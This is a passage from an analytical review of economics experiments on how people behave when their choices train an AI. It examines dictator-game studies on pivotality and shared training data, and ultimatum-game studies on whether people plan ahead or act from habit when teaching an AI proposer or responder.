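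Self-interest therefore predicts more selfish choices in Offspring Switch than in Switch. Dictators instead chose X less often in Offspring Switch (48 percent of conflict games) than in Switch (58 percent, p = 0.039). This is the experiment's best evidence that people care about a later group once they are at risk themselves, but it is not strong. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and only under the most lenient method the researchers used.

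The comparison with Offspring is more reliable. The researchers' calculation predicts a drop of 17 points in the conflict games, from 100 to 83 percent, but the observed drop was 25 points. The calculation also treats the dictator as the only person training the successors' AI, although she supplies only half of the data. If she determines the AI's decision only half the time, the receiver must gain more than 17 times her cost, and no game in the experiment has a ratio that high. Someone who reasoned this way and cared only about money would have kept choosing X in every conflict game.

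Dictators had read only that the AI would face games of the same type as theirs. If they had known the six possible games from which the researchers drew the 31st, they would have had even less reason to change. X gave the pair the larger total in all six, so a selfish person with an even chance of being on either side should want the AI to choose X.

So the risk probably did more than change the dictators' financial interests. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that it made them think as if behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules for a society without knowing one's own place in it. Another explanation they consider is that pessimistic people may have exaggerated the chance or the cost of a swap. They favour the first explanation, partly because dictators who were behind would have gained from a swap. But they did not ask dictators how likely they thought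 a loss was, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

### What changed between versions of the paper

In the first working paper under the same title, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) wrote that behaviour had changed even though selfish choices still maximised the dictators' expected earnings. By the December 2021 version, they had calculated that a money-maximiser would choose Y in 30 percent of all games in Switch and 20 percent in Offspring Switch, and they now claimed only that money could not fully explain the change. They also made the comparison with Rawls more prominent. In the earlier introduction, they had presented the swap as a way of making the harm to the receiver more vivid.

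In the version published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) keep their main conclusion that people behave more prosocially only when they risk harm from the AI themselves. They dropped the word "significantly" from the abstract's description of the increase in egalitarian decisions.

### Sharing the training data

A dictator in Baseline trained her pair's AI alone. Most systems that learn from people combine data from many of them, so each person's pivotality, the effect of her choices on what the AI does, is small. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied pivotality directly, using the same games and algorithm and students from the same university.

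The analysis covers 127 dictators in four groups. The Full Pivotality group is the first experiment's Baseline group of 34 people, renamed. In No Pivotality, the AI learned from the dictator and 99 earlier dictators, each weighted at 1 percent. In Shared Pivotality, the AI learned equally from the dictator and one earlier dictator, and its decision determined payments to both their pairs. In Full Pivotality-Others, the dictator alone trained an AI that decided for a different pair, while a dictator from another pair trained the AI that decided for her own pair.

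| Group | Dictators | X, all games | X, conflict games | Weight on receiver when behind | Weight on receiver when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% | −0.05 | 0.25 |

In the conflict games, dictators who shared the training chose X, the selfish option, about 14 percentage points more often than those in Full Pivotality (p = 0.010 for Shared Pivotality and p = 0.019 for No Pivotality). Both differences are a little over 0.6 standard deviations, or between two and three more selfish choices out of 18.

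Part of the gap may come from differences in who was in each group. Economics students tended to choose X more often, and they made up 34 percent of the participants in Full Pivotality but about half in the two groups that shared the training. Controlling for field of study, age, gender and semester shrank the difference across all 30 games from 8.9 to 6.5 points for No Pivotality and from 7.0 to 5.9 for Shared Pivotality. Both differences were then significant only at the 10 percent level. The 34 people in Full Pivotality don't seem to have been unusually generous, though, since the Externality, Offspring and Full Pivotality-Others groups chose X at similar rates.

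### Whether a large dataset is an excuse

Klockmann and colleagues conclude that "Big Data offers an excuse for selfish behavior". They think a person who supplies only a small part of the data feels less responsible for what the AI does, and so finds it easier to take the money.

A simple comparison of costs and gains would not produce this result. When an AI copies a dictator's choice for her own pair, it repeats both the cost to her and the gain to the receiver. Someone willing to give up €1 whenever the receiver gains at least €2 should do so whether her choice counts once or twice. Reducing her influence makes the later cost and gain smaller but doesn't change the ratio between them. If her choices change anyway, she is probably putting less weight on the receiver.

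The researchers also considered whether dictators with little influence on their later pay try to make up for it by taking more now. They tested this with Full Pivotality-Others, where dictators had no influence on their own later pay but full control over someone else's. These dictators' choices did not differ significantly from those in Full Pivotality (p = 0.69). But the 95 percent interval for the difference reaches 15 points, enough to include the whole effect of sharing the data, so this comparison alone does not rule out the idea.

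Comparing Full Pivotality-Others with No Pivotality is a better test. Dictators in both groups had almost no influence on their own later pay but differed in how much they controlled the AI. Those with full control chose X 12 points less often in the conflict games, and the published means and standard errors give a p-value of about 0.04. This supports the researchers' view that influence over the AI matters more than later pay, though with about 30 people in each group, the result needs repeating.

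The Shared Pivotality result fits the idea of an excuse particularly well. Dictators in this condition supplied half of the data, and their choices also affected a second pair, yet they were about as selfish as people who supplied 1 percent. Sharing responsibility with just one other person may be enough of an excuse. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the true value could be halfway between the 66 percent of Full Pivotality and the 80 percent of No Pivotality.

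The evidence from beliefs is weaker. After making their own choices, dictators in the three groups other than Full Pivotality guessed what an AI trained only on the others' data would do in several games, earning €1 for each correct guess. In Full Pivotality-Others, dictators' own rate of selfish choices was 13.5 points higher for each additional guess that the AI would be selfish. In No Pivotality, the difference was 5.3 points and not significant. Klockmann and colleagues infer that people without influence did not need to believe that others were selfish to be selfish themselves. But the two figures do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.09). People also tend to assume that others are like them, so their own choices may have shaped their guesses.

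A feeling of being observed could produce the same pattern. In both groups with full pivotality, the AI decided by predicting what one particular dictator would do, and that dictator may have wanted the prediction to be flattering. In the other two groups, each dictator's choices were mixed with other people's, which made them less visible. The researchers did not measure how responsible or how observed the dictators felt.

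The word "excuse" also suggests that people with little influence behave worse than they ordinarily would. The experiment cannot show this, because no dictators played without an AI. Perhaps 80 percent is the ordinary rate of selfish choices in these conflict games, and people are more generous only when they alone are responsible for an AI. Klockmann and colleagues point out that their fully pivotal dictators gave positive weight to receivers who were already ahead, which researchers do not usually find. This favours the explanation that sole responsibility makes people more generous. In that case a large dataset would record how people ordinarily behave rather than corrupt the training signal.

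The team first released this study in 2021 as a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*. In 2025 the same three researchers published *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, which is probably the final version, judging by its title.

### Why the two games seem to disagree

In Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum game, people rejected unfair offers more often even when only others would meet the AI. In Klockmann and colleagues' dictator game, telling people that an AI would also decide for others changed nothing. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who trained an AI for others with people who trained no AI, while Klockmann and colleagues compared people who trained an AI for themselves and others with people who trained one only for themselves.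 Klockmann and colleagues' Baseline dictators already knew that an AI was learning from them, and the researchers say they were not studying the effect of that knowledge.

Some comparisons roughly match. Both teams had people who trained an AI only for themselves and people who trained one only for others. The dictator experiments have no untrained group, but No Pivotality comes closest because each person in it supplied just 1 percent of the data. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, with the dictator game figures calculated from the conflict games. A positive number means that the first group named rejected more unfair offers or made fewer selfish choices.

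| Comparison | Ultimatum game, Experiment 2 | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| AI for self and AI for others | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| AI for self and little or no training | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| AI for others and little or no training | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The results of the two games match closely on these comparisons. In both, people who trained an AI gave up more money than people who trained none or had hardly any influence, and it made little difference whether the AI would decide for them or for others. The match is partly luck, because each figure for the dictator game could be off by half a standard deviation, and the first experiment with the ultimatum game gave 0.36 instead of 0.62. No Pivotality is also an imperfect substitute for a control condition. If having 99 other trainers gave people an excuse to be selfish, that group was more selfish than it would have been without any AI, and the last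 two figures are too high.

Even so, the difference in comparison groups is enough to explain the apparent conflict. It is the only proposed explanation that existing data come close to confirming or ruling out. A dictator game with an ordinary control condition would settle the question.

Other differences between the games could still matter. Dictators give money away, whereas responders destroy it, but this difference does not explain why the successor pair had no effect. One might expect people to be readier to give money away than to destroy it, which would make an effect more likely among dictators.

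What the AI learns may matter more than where the money goes. If an AI proposer learns to make better offers, people receive more and no person receives less. If an AI learns to imitate a generous dictator, a future receiver gains at the expense of a future dictator. Averaged over the six prices in the conflict games, choosing Y gives the receiver €3.07 but costs the dictator €1.87. Someone who cares equally about both strangers would see an average benefit of only €1.20, and a loss at the highest price. In the formula for S, the value a person places on teaching the AI, h is therefore smaller in the dictator game, so a prosocial motive adds less to S. This could explain why dictators ignored the successor pair, but no experiment has tested it by varying who pays for the AI's generosity.

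The two teams also described the AI differently. Klockmann and colleagues explained their algorithm, checked that participants understood the rules, and used it to decide real payments at the end of the session. Participants in the ultimatum game read only that an AI would learn from their responses, and may have imagined that it would learn more from them than any real system could. Treiman and colleagues later found in *Opting In?* that brief and detailed disclosures changed behaviour by similar amounts, so the length of the explanation is probably not important. It is still unknown whether people respond differently to an AI that imitates them than to one whose learning rule they have to guess.

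The studies also differed in the share of the training data each participant provided. Klockmann and colleagues argue that if people ignore the effect on others when they alone train the AI, they are unlikely to consider it when they are one of many. Participants in the ultimatum game changed their choices without knowing how large their share was, perhaps because doing so cost them little.

Anger could also contribute to the training effect among responders, who, unlike dictators, have just received a bad offer. It can't explain the effect alone, because people in the control condition received the same bad offers and rejected fewer of them. But it could strengthen the effect if training gives people another reason to reject offers they already want to reject. The dictator experiments show that people can respond to their influence over an AI when nobody has provoked them. The 2023 paper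 doesn't report separate training effects for human and AI proposers, which would help show whether anger contributes.

The stakes were far higher in the dictator game. The average sacrifice in a conflict game reduced expected pay by about 6 cents, while rejecting even a $3 offer reduced it by less than 1 cent. People who will spend a fraction of a cent on a stranger's AI may not spend 6 cents. But even at the higher stakes, dictators with full control over an AI for another pair were more generous than those with 1 percent control, so higher stakes do not by themselves prevent the effect. Neither study varied the stakes while keeping the game the same, and the participants also differed, with German students in one and users of an online research site in the other.

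## Whether people plan ahead when they train an AI

After the first experiments, Wouter Kool thought participants who expected to meet the AI again had been planning ahead. He told TRIADS that they gave up a little money so they could "cash in" at the next session. By August 2024 he was less sure. He told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and could simply have been "taking the easy way out" by rejecting offers that seemed unfair.

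The original design could not distinguish between these explanations because the AI was learning to make offers. A participant who rejected $2 out of annoyance pressed the same key as one who rejected it to get better offers later. Planning can be detected only in a game where a person who thinks about later earnings accepts an offer that an annoyed person rejects. Treiman, Ho and Kool created such a game by giving the AI the other role.

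### An AI that learns to respond

In the three experiments of *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman and colleagues again had people accept or reject offers. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI to respond to offers. Either the same participants or other people would make offers to that AI at a follow-up session. They told the remaining participants nothing about training.

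The change of role reverses which choice is more profitable. Someone who accepts $2 earns that money and gives the AI an example of accepting a low offer, so when she returns as the proposer, she can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. If she rejects the $2, she earns nothing in that round and gives the AI an example of rejecting a low offer, so she may later have to offer it $4 or $5 to get a deal.

Suppose the first session has six offers, one of each amount from $1 to $6, and the follow-up has six proposals. Suppose also that the AI copies the participant exactly and that she always proposes the lowest amount it will accept. Her earnings in game dollars are then as follows.

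| Offers she rejects | First session | Lowest offer the AI accepts | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $1 | $54 | $75 |
| $1 | $20 | $2 | $48 | $68 |
| $1 and $2 | $18 | $3 | $42 | $60 |
| $1 to $3 | $15 | $4 | $36 | $51 |
| $1 to $4 | $11 | $5 | $30 | $41 |

Rejecting the three unfair offers costs her $6 in the first session and another $18 at the follow-up. If the AI learns from so many people that her choices make no difference, she loses only the $6. A selfish person who believed she had enough influence had a good reason to reject low offers when training an AI proposer, but she has no such reason with an AI responder, however much influence she thinks she has.

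A participant who trains the AI for strangers and wants them to earn more should accept low offers, just as a strategic participant should. An AI that accepts $1 lets the next participant keep $9, while an AI that refuses unfair offers leaves a stingy proposer with nothing and makes everyone else offer more to get a deal.

A participant may still reject an offer because she dislikes it, or because she wants AI systems to refuse unfair deals on principle, even at a cost to the people who deal with them. She may also have overlooked the change of role and assumed that a rejection teaches the AI to be generous, as it might if the AI were a proposer.

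### How far planning would lower rejections

Fehr and Schmidt's formula suggests how large a change to expect. S is the value a responder places on teaching the AI by rejecting an offer. It is negative for someone who will later make proposals to the AI and wants to profit from them. In the example above, each dollar added to the AI's minimum costs her $6 at the follow-up, so S is −6 if she is certain that her rejection will add a dollar and −2 if she thinks the chance is one in three.

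The minimum acceptable offer is still (10α + S) / (1 + 2α), or zero if that is negative. For the four types of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, it changes as follows.

| α | Assumed share of people | Minimum when S = 0 | Minimum when S = −2 | Minimum when S = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 | $1.50 | $0.00 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 | $2.67 | $1.33 |
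| 4 | 10% | $4.44 | $4.22 | $3.78 |

With no AI, these people reject 60 percent of offers from $1 to $3. If everyone planned ahead, they would reject 40 percent when S was −2 and 20 percent when S was −6. The calculation gives every rejection the same value, and the assumed types are rough. Still, widespread planning should greatly reduce rejections, even among people who dislike unequal splits and think they have only modest influence.

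### More rejections than usual, or just as many

Treiman and colleagues did not find that people took the profitable course. They report in their abstract that participants rejected unfair offers, and infer that people were "more inclined to rely on intuition when training AI". They do not say there whether the training groups rejected more offers than the control group or simply did not reject fewer, and the result would mean something different in each case.

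If the groups rejected unfair offers equally often, the announcement had no detectable effect on the average rejection rate, and most participants probably decided each round without considering later ones. They would have missed or ignored a chance to earn more, but nothing would suggest that training had made them more intuitive, because the control group would have been just as intuitive without it.

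A higher rejection rate in the training groups would be more surprising. People who ignore the future behave like the control group, so inattention alone cannot produce extra rejections. Something about the announcement would have to have made participants more willing to give up money, even though this would also make the AI a less profitable partner for the next person. The word "more" in the researchers' conclusion suggests this result, as do the extra rejections in their earlier experiments. But the wording is weak evidence, because the researchers could have used similar words if participants had only kept rejecting offers as before.

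Both possibilities count against the idea that most people train an AI with their later earnings in mind, but they don't rule out that a minority does. If one participant in five planned as in the last column of the table and everyone else played as usual, the average rejection rate would fall from 60 to 52 percent. This is a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which an experiment the size of those in 2023 would usually fail to detect.

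An average could also hide planners if other participants reject more than usual to teach the AI fairness. Counting the people who accept every offer would be a better way to find them. In Fehr and Schmidt's population, 30 percent of people accept every offer when there is no AI, and 60 percent would if everyone planned with S at −6. If more people accepted everything and more people also rejected every unfair offer, that would show that the announcement had pushed participants in opposite directions.

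### Whether rejecting an offer means not thinking

The title of the 2025 paper refers to dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind, often called System 1, and a slow, effortful kind, called System 2. Treiman and colleagues use the usual dual-process account of the ultimatum game, in which people feel an immediate urge to reject an unfair offer and need effort to remember that $2 is better than nothing. In their experiments, participants who respond intuitively reject unfair offers, while those who deliberate accept them to earn more now and later.

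A participant might also reject a low offer after careful thought. She might reason that people will make proposals to this AI and offer as little as it will accept, and she would rather it held out for an even split. This takes at least as much foresight as adding up her own earnings over two sessions. The experiment can't distinguish her from someone who rejected the offer on impulse because it felt insulting. It is therefore much better evidence that participants didn't plan for profit than that they didn't deliberate.

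Some other evidence ties rejections to a lack of thought, which supports the inference to intuition. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which time limits or mental fatigue made responders reject more unfair offers. In Grimm and Mengel's *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), responders who waited about ten minutes before answering accepted more low offers. But a delay also gives anger time to fade, so this result does not show that people used those minutes to think.

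Psychologists also measure reflection with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In a study of 184 students at California State University San Marcos who received a single offer of $2 out of $10, 54 percent accepted. Those who accepted had solved slightly more of these puzzles, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Whether students described themselves as analytical or intuitive thinkers did not reliably predict their choice.

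Another 306 students at the same university responded to 20 offers. They accepted 20 percent of the $1 offers, 27 percent of the $2 offers and 45 percent of the $3 offers, but 96 percent of the even splits. Students who did well on the puzzles again accepted more offers, with a correlation of 0.14. The relationship was no clearer for low offers than for high ones, so reflective students seemed slightly more willing to accept offers in general.

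A correlation of 0.14 is too small to support much of the argument. It means that a student one standard deviation better at the puzzles accepted offers at a rate 0.14 standard deviations higher. In the 2023 experiments, being told about training changed the acceptance of unfair offers by about half a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the announcement would have had to make participants more than three standard deviations less reflective to produce that change through reflection alone. A picture of a webcam and a sentence of instructions are unlikely to do that. The experiments with time limits suggest that how carefully people think at a given moment may matter more than their general ability to solve puzzles. If so, Treiman and colleagues would need to show that training makes people think less carefully at that moment.

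Other experiments link rejecting unfair offers to self-control. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to interfere with a part of the brain thought to help people resist selfish impulses. Responders then accepted more unfair offers. On this account, people need self-control to resist taking the money. If rejection were simply automatic, weakening self-control should have made it more common.

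### What eye movements and response times can show

Wei and colleagues tried to measure the contributions of intuition and deliberation separately. They compared splits that gave the responder less than the proposer with splits that gave the responder at least as much. On the poorer splits, intuition was supposed to favour rejection and deliberation acceptance, while on the better splits both favoured acceptance. Let A be the strength of the automatic process and C that of the controlled process, both between 0 and 1. If the two work independently, then

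share of poorer splits rejected = A × (1 − C)

share of better splits accepted = A + C − A × C.

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one gives C. With the students' average rates, C is 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43, and A is 0.50 / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.88.

The method assumes that every rejection of a poorer split comes from the automatic process. Suppose the students are then told they are training an AI and, after careful thought, reject 70 percent of the poorer splits. C falls to 0.23 and A rises to about 0.91. The calculation now shows much less deliberation, although the students have deliberated more. An experiment on AI training that used this method would have the same problem as the 2025 experiments.

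The students' eye movements offer more independent evidence, but it is mixed. Students with a higher A decided faster, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only −0.21. Students were also more likely to reject an offer when they had looked back and forth more often between the two payoffs. This suggests that they compared the shares before rejecting, rather than rejecting by reflex, though the comparison may have taken little effort. On average, they took two seconds to answer a poorer split and one and a half seconds to answer a better one.

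Response times are doubtful evidence of deliberation. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) reports a bidding contest with 1,395 participants, some of whom read that their opponent was a particular kind of machine. Across more than 116,000 timed bids, the descriptions changed how people bid but not how quickly they responded. If beliefs about an opponent can change decisions without changing their speed, equal response times in a training group and a control group would not show that both groups thought about the problem in the same way.

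Differences in speed are easier to interpret when choices change too. In the dictator game experiments of Klockmann and colleagues, dictators who faced a possible swap of later payments were more generous and slower to decide, so their generosity does not look like a quick, unchecked response.

The later experiments in *Opting In?* also fit poorly with the idea that people reject offers because they aren't thinking. If a lack of thought caused the extra rejections, we would expect them from the participants who skipped the information about training, but Treiman and colleagues found them among those who chose to read it. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants decided for themselves whether to read the information, and those who did may not have worked out its consequences. But it comes from the same team and the same game as the previous year's study, and it weighs against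 that study's conclusion.

Researchers could improve the 2025 design by asking participants, before the first round, which response would earn them more at the follow-up, and paying them for a correct answer. Participants who know that accepting would earn them more but still reject have chosen to give up the money. If most participants answer wrongly, the problem is that they misunderstand the game. Researchers could then test for intuition more directly by giving some participants a short time limit and making others wait. If the training effect is intuitive, it should be larger under the time limit.

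### Responders with a reputation to protect

People can take the future into account in an ultimatum game. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The Nature of Human Altruism*, had responders play ten games, each with a different proposer. Proposers could see the responder's earlier decisions in one condition but not in the other. Responders demanded higher offers when proposers could see those decisions.

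A responder can earn more over a series of games by building a reputation for rejecting low offers. Suppose proposers offer $3 to a responder who has accepted $3 before, but $5 to one who has refused it. Rejecting the first $3 offer costs her $3, but each later offer is $2 higher, so she is ahead after two more games. Over ten games, she gives up $3 and gains $18. A rejection late in the series has fewer games in which to pay off, and a rejection in the last game can't pay off at all. Someone who cared only about money would therefore become less demanding towards the end.

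A record seen by other people resembles a training signal, because in both cases a choice made now shapes later offers or responses. But a responder with a visible record can easily imagine its effect by asking what she would offer someone with that record. She also sees the effect in the next game, when a new proposer reads the record before making an offer.

The comparison is also limited because planning and anger both favour rejecting low offers when a responder has a reputation to protect. The prospect of later profit gives her another reason to do what she may already want to do. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, a participant who wanted the later profit had to accept offers she resented. Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment shows that responders become tougher when this increases their later profit, but it does not show that they will accept unfair offers for the same reason.

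In this respect the experiment is closer to the original AI-training design, in which the AI learned to make offers. Kool's remark about cashing in would apply well to Fehr and Fischbacher's responders.

### Teaching a computer opponent

Economists use the term *strategic teaching* for accepting a lower payoff now so that an opponent who learns from one's actions will behave more favourably later. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) looked for it in games between people and learning algorithms. Each participant and a computer acted as rival firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce, and the price fell as their total output rose. The computer followed one of five learning rules, but the researchers did not tell participants which.

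Suppose two firms each earn a profit per unit of 12 minus the total number of units they produce together. If each produces 4 units, the profit per unit is 4 and each firm earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output.

Now suppose the computer always chooses the output that would have been best against the participant's last choice. If the participant raises her output to 6 while the computer still produces 4, the profit per unit drops to 2 and she earns only 12. In the next round the computer cuts its output to 3, its best response to 6, and she earns 6 × 3 = 18. She gives up 4 in the first round and gains 2 in each later round, so she recovers the loss after two of them.

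She also has to keep passing up a larger profit in the current round. Once the computer produces 3, she could earn 20.25 instead of 18 by cutting her own output to 4.5, but the computer would respond by producing more, and her advantage would shrink. Similarly, to keep an AI responder easy to deal with, the person training it has to pass up the satisfaction of rejecting an insulting offer.

Duersch and colleagues found that strategic teaching was common and that participants could exploit every kind of algorithm except one that imitated. The example suggests why imitation was the exception. When the participant produces 6 and the computer 4, she earns 12 and the computer earns 8. A computer that copies the more successful firm then also produces 6, which reduces the profit per unit to zero, so both earn nothing. Because high output by the participant leads some algorithms to produce less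 and others to produce more, she has to find out which kind she faces.

In that experiment she could, because she saw after each round how the computer had reacted. Treiman and colleagues' participants could not see the AI react to their training before the follow-up, so they could hardly plan around a learning rule that they didn't know and had no chance to discover.

Feedback can also make people seem to plan ahead when they haven't. Someone may raise her output by accident, notice that the computer lowers its own, and keep producing more because it works. Some of the teaching that Duersch and colleagues observed may have begun this way. An AI-training experiment without feedback requires participants to foresee the whole sequence, so it could find little planning even among people who would learn to teach the AI within a few rounds if they saw its responses.

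### What the AI-training experiments leave out

The three settings differ in several ways that could affect whether people plan.

| | Training an AI responder | Building a reputation | Teaching a computer rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns from the choices | An AI | Later human proposers | A computer program |
| When the effect appears | At a follow-up session | In the next game | In the next round |
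| Chance to see the effect and adjust | None during training | After every game | After every round |
| Role when the benefit arrives | Proposer instead of responder | Responder, as before | Firm, as before |
| Effect of planning on rejections | Fewer | More | No offers to reject |

Changing roles may be especially demanding. A participant deciding whether to accept $2 has to imagine herself on the other side of the game, making an offer to a machine that responds as she does now. In the other two settings, people stay in the same position and want the same thing throughout. Even participants who thought about the future could have concluded that a fair AI must be good for them without imagining this switch.

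The delay also matters, because participants collect the benefit only if they return for the follow-up. Those who doubt that they will return, or that the AI will have learned from them, have less reason to accept an offer they dislike. But this doubt doesn't give them a reason to reject it. It could therefore explain a rejection rate as high as the control group's, but not a higher one.

Information about the opponent might replace some of the missing feedback. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back*, people changed their bids after reading a description of their competitor. Telling participants in an AI-training experiment that "the AI will accept any amount you accept" might similarly help them see the profitable choice. Klockmann and colleagues did explain their algorithm, but their game had no bad offers to accept, so we can't tell from it what such an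 explanation would do here.

The most useful experiment would keep the AI responder and let participants see the effects of their training. Participants could respond to six offers, make six proposals to an AI trained on those responses, and repeat this block several times. Someone who had rejected everything below $4 would see the AI reject her offer of $2 and could train it differently in the next block. A control group would alternate between the same roles with an AI trained by someone else. If rejections fell over the blocks only among people training their own AI, participants would have learned to plan for profit once they could see the effects of their training. If they kept rejecting offers after watching the AI refuse their own low ones, ignorance of the consequences would no longer explain their rejections.

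## Whether the change lasts after training ends

Someone who rejects low offers only to improve an AI has no reason to continue once the AI has stopped learning. For their 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back to play the ultimatum game again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers concluded that this behaviour "had become habitual".

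### What the second session adds

When training ends, S, the value of teaching the AI, falls to zero in the formula for the minimum acceptable offer. A responder with α = 0.5 and S = 2 has a minimum of $3.50 while she trains the AI, so she rejects $3. Afterwards her minimum should return to $2.50, and she should accept $3. If she still rejects it, she may think teaching the AI still has value, her α may have risen above 0.75, or something outside the formula may be influencing her.

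The abstract of the 2024 paper omits the second session's acceptance rates, the delay before it, and the share of people who returned. Some guidance comes from the follow-up that Treiman and colleagues planned for the 2023 experiments, mainly to give people a reason to care about the AI they were training. If the 2024 sessions kept that follow-up's 15 percent bonus and the same 24 rounds, rejecting every unfair offer in the second session cost 15 cents in expected pay, three times as much as before. The control group faced the same cost, so the cost alone would not explain a remaining difference between the groups.

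A significant difference in the second session shows only that some of the change lasted, not how much. Suppose 50 people from each group came back, and those who had trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers by half a standard deviation. The 95 percent interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations, so the effect could have shrunk considerably since the first session, or not at all.

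### What psychologists mean by a habit

In everyday speech, a habit is anything a person keeps doing. Wouter Kool used the word in roughly this sense when he told WashU that "the behavior continued even when it was not called for anymore". Psychologists who study learning usually use it more narrowly, to mean an action that a familiar situation triggers because the person has often repeated it there, whether or not they still want the result.

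The standard laboratory test for a habit is to change the value of what the action produces. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it now presses less. If it presses about as often as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

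The second session partly resembles this test, because people kept rejecting offers after rejection had stopped improving an AI. But rejection still denied the proposer the larger share and spared the responder an unequal split, and many people give up money for those results even when they have no AI to train. A returning participant may therefore reject $2 because she wants what the rejection achieves, whereas a rat that has eaten its fill has little other reason to press the lever.

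Participants also had little opportunity to form a habit. If the 2024 sessions followed the 2023 design, they saw each amount only four times, and training added perhaps two to four rejections per person. Habits usually take far more repetition to form. Participants also had no time limit, so they could stop to override an automatic response.

Researchers could run a stronger test by raising the price of rejection in the second session for a random half of the participants. Most people should then reject less often, but those acting from habit should cut back less than the control group. Researchers could also vary the length of the first session. If the behaviour is a habit, it should last better after 240 rounds than after 24. If it lasts equally well after six rounds, repetition is probably not the cause.

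### Consistency and disbelief

People like to act as they have acted before. Someone who turned down $3 last week may feel foolish taking it today, even if her original reason no longer applies. Members of the control group, who accepted more unfair offers the first time, may likewise want to keep accepting them. The desire for consistency could therefore preserve any difference between the groups, whatever caused it.

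Researchers could test whether people try to stay consistent with their earlier choices by reversing the order. They could tell returning members of the control group that their choices will now train an AI, and compare them with newcomers who hear the same thing. If people try to stay consistent, the returning players should respond less to the announcement. A habit of accepting offers would have the same effect, but it doesn't depend on remembering earlier answers, so reminding participants of what they chose last time should strengthen consistency and have little effect on habit.

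Returning participants may also have doubted that the training was over. The same research team had earlier told them that an AI was learning from their choices, and some of the offers still came from an AI. If so, S never fell to zero. At these stakes, even a faint suspicion could make rejecting an offer worth the money lost.

If the change lasts because people don't believe that training has ended, it should last mainly among those who say afterwards that they thought the AI was still learning. If nobody expects a third session, it should also last more among people who trained an AI for others than among those who trained one for themselves. A selfish participant would gain nothing from further training, even if she believed it was continuing, while someone who wanted to help future players would still have a reason to reject. Explanations based on habit or consistency don't predict this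 difference.

### Who came back

The groups could differ in the second session even if training had no lasting effect on anyone, because different kinds of people might return from each group. For example, two groups of 100 people might each contain 50 tough responders, who ordinarily reject 10 of the 12 unfair offers, and 50 easygoing ones, who reject 4. If 30 of each kind return in the control group, they reject 7 offers on average. If 40 tough and 20 easygoing responders return in the training group, they reject 8 on average. Both groups have lost 40 people, so comparing their return rates would not reveal the problem.

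This pattern is plausible when participants expect to meet the AI they have trained, because those who gave up money to teach it fairness have more reason to return than those who took every offer. But people who rejected many offers might instead have stayed away because they were disappointed with their small bonus, in which case the second session would understate the lasting effect.

Researchers could see how serious the drop-out problem is by comparing, within each group, the first-session choices of people who returned with those of people who did not. If drop-out explains the result, the trainers who returned should already have been tougher in the first session than those who did not, and this gap should be larger than the one in the control group. An even better safeguard is to have everyone play a few rounds before the researchers mention training, so that they can compare each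 person's later choices with that person's earlier ones.

The expectation of meeting a trained AI could also matter by causing disappointment. If the 2024 participants expected an AI that they had taught to be fair, they had reason, unlike the control group, to feel let down by another batch of $1 and $2 offers.

*Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, a small brain-imaging experiment, suggests that what people are used to affects what they will accept. Its 27 participants played a fair and an unfair block of the ultimatum game. Those who started with the fair block rejected 35 percent of offers, compared with 19 percent for those who started with the unfair block (p = 0.029). The published averages for the two orders and the two blocks are inconsistent with each other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In Treiman and colleagues' study, the groups would have differed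 only in what they expected, since the offers in the first session were the same for everyone. This kind of disappointment should be strongest when the AI makes the offer and weak or absent when a human does.

### Learning to dislike unequal splits

Training an AI might also change what a person regards as fair. In the formula, S would return to zero after training, but α would stay higher than before. Kool's remark about "the easy way out" and Treiman and colleagues' 2025 appeal to intuition both fit this explanation. If the announcement stirs up a dislike that people already have, and that dislike fades slowly, the behaviour can last without any new habit.

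Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues found in two experiments that a short experience can change how people respond to unequal splits (*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*, 2025). They focused on splits that favour the responder, which people rarely reject. In the first experiment, 200 participants began by responding to divisions of a dollar that gave them between 10 and 90 cents. They then made decisions for another responder, called the Teacher, at no cost or benefit to themselves. After each decision, they learned whether the Teacher would have accepted the offer and how fair the Teacher thought it was. Finally, they played for themselves again.

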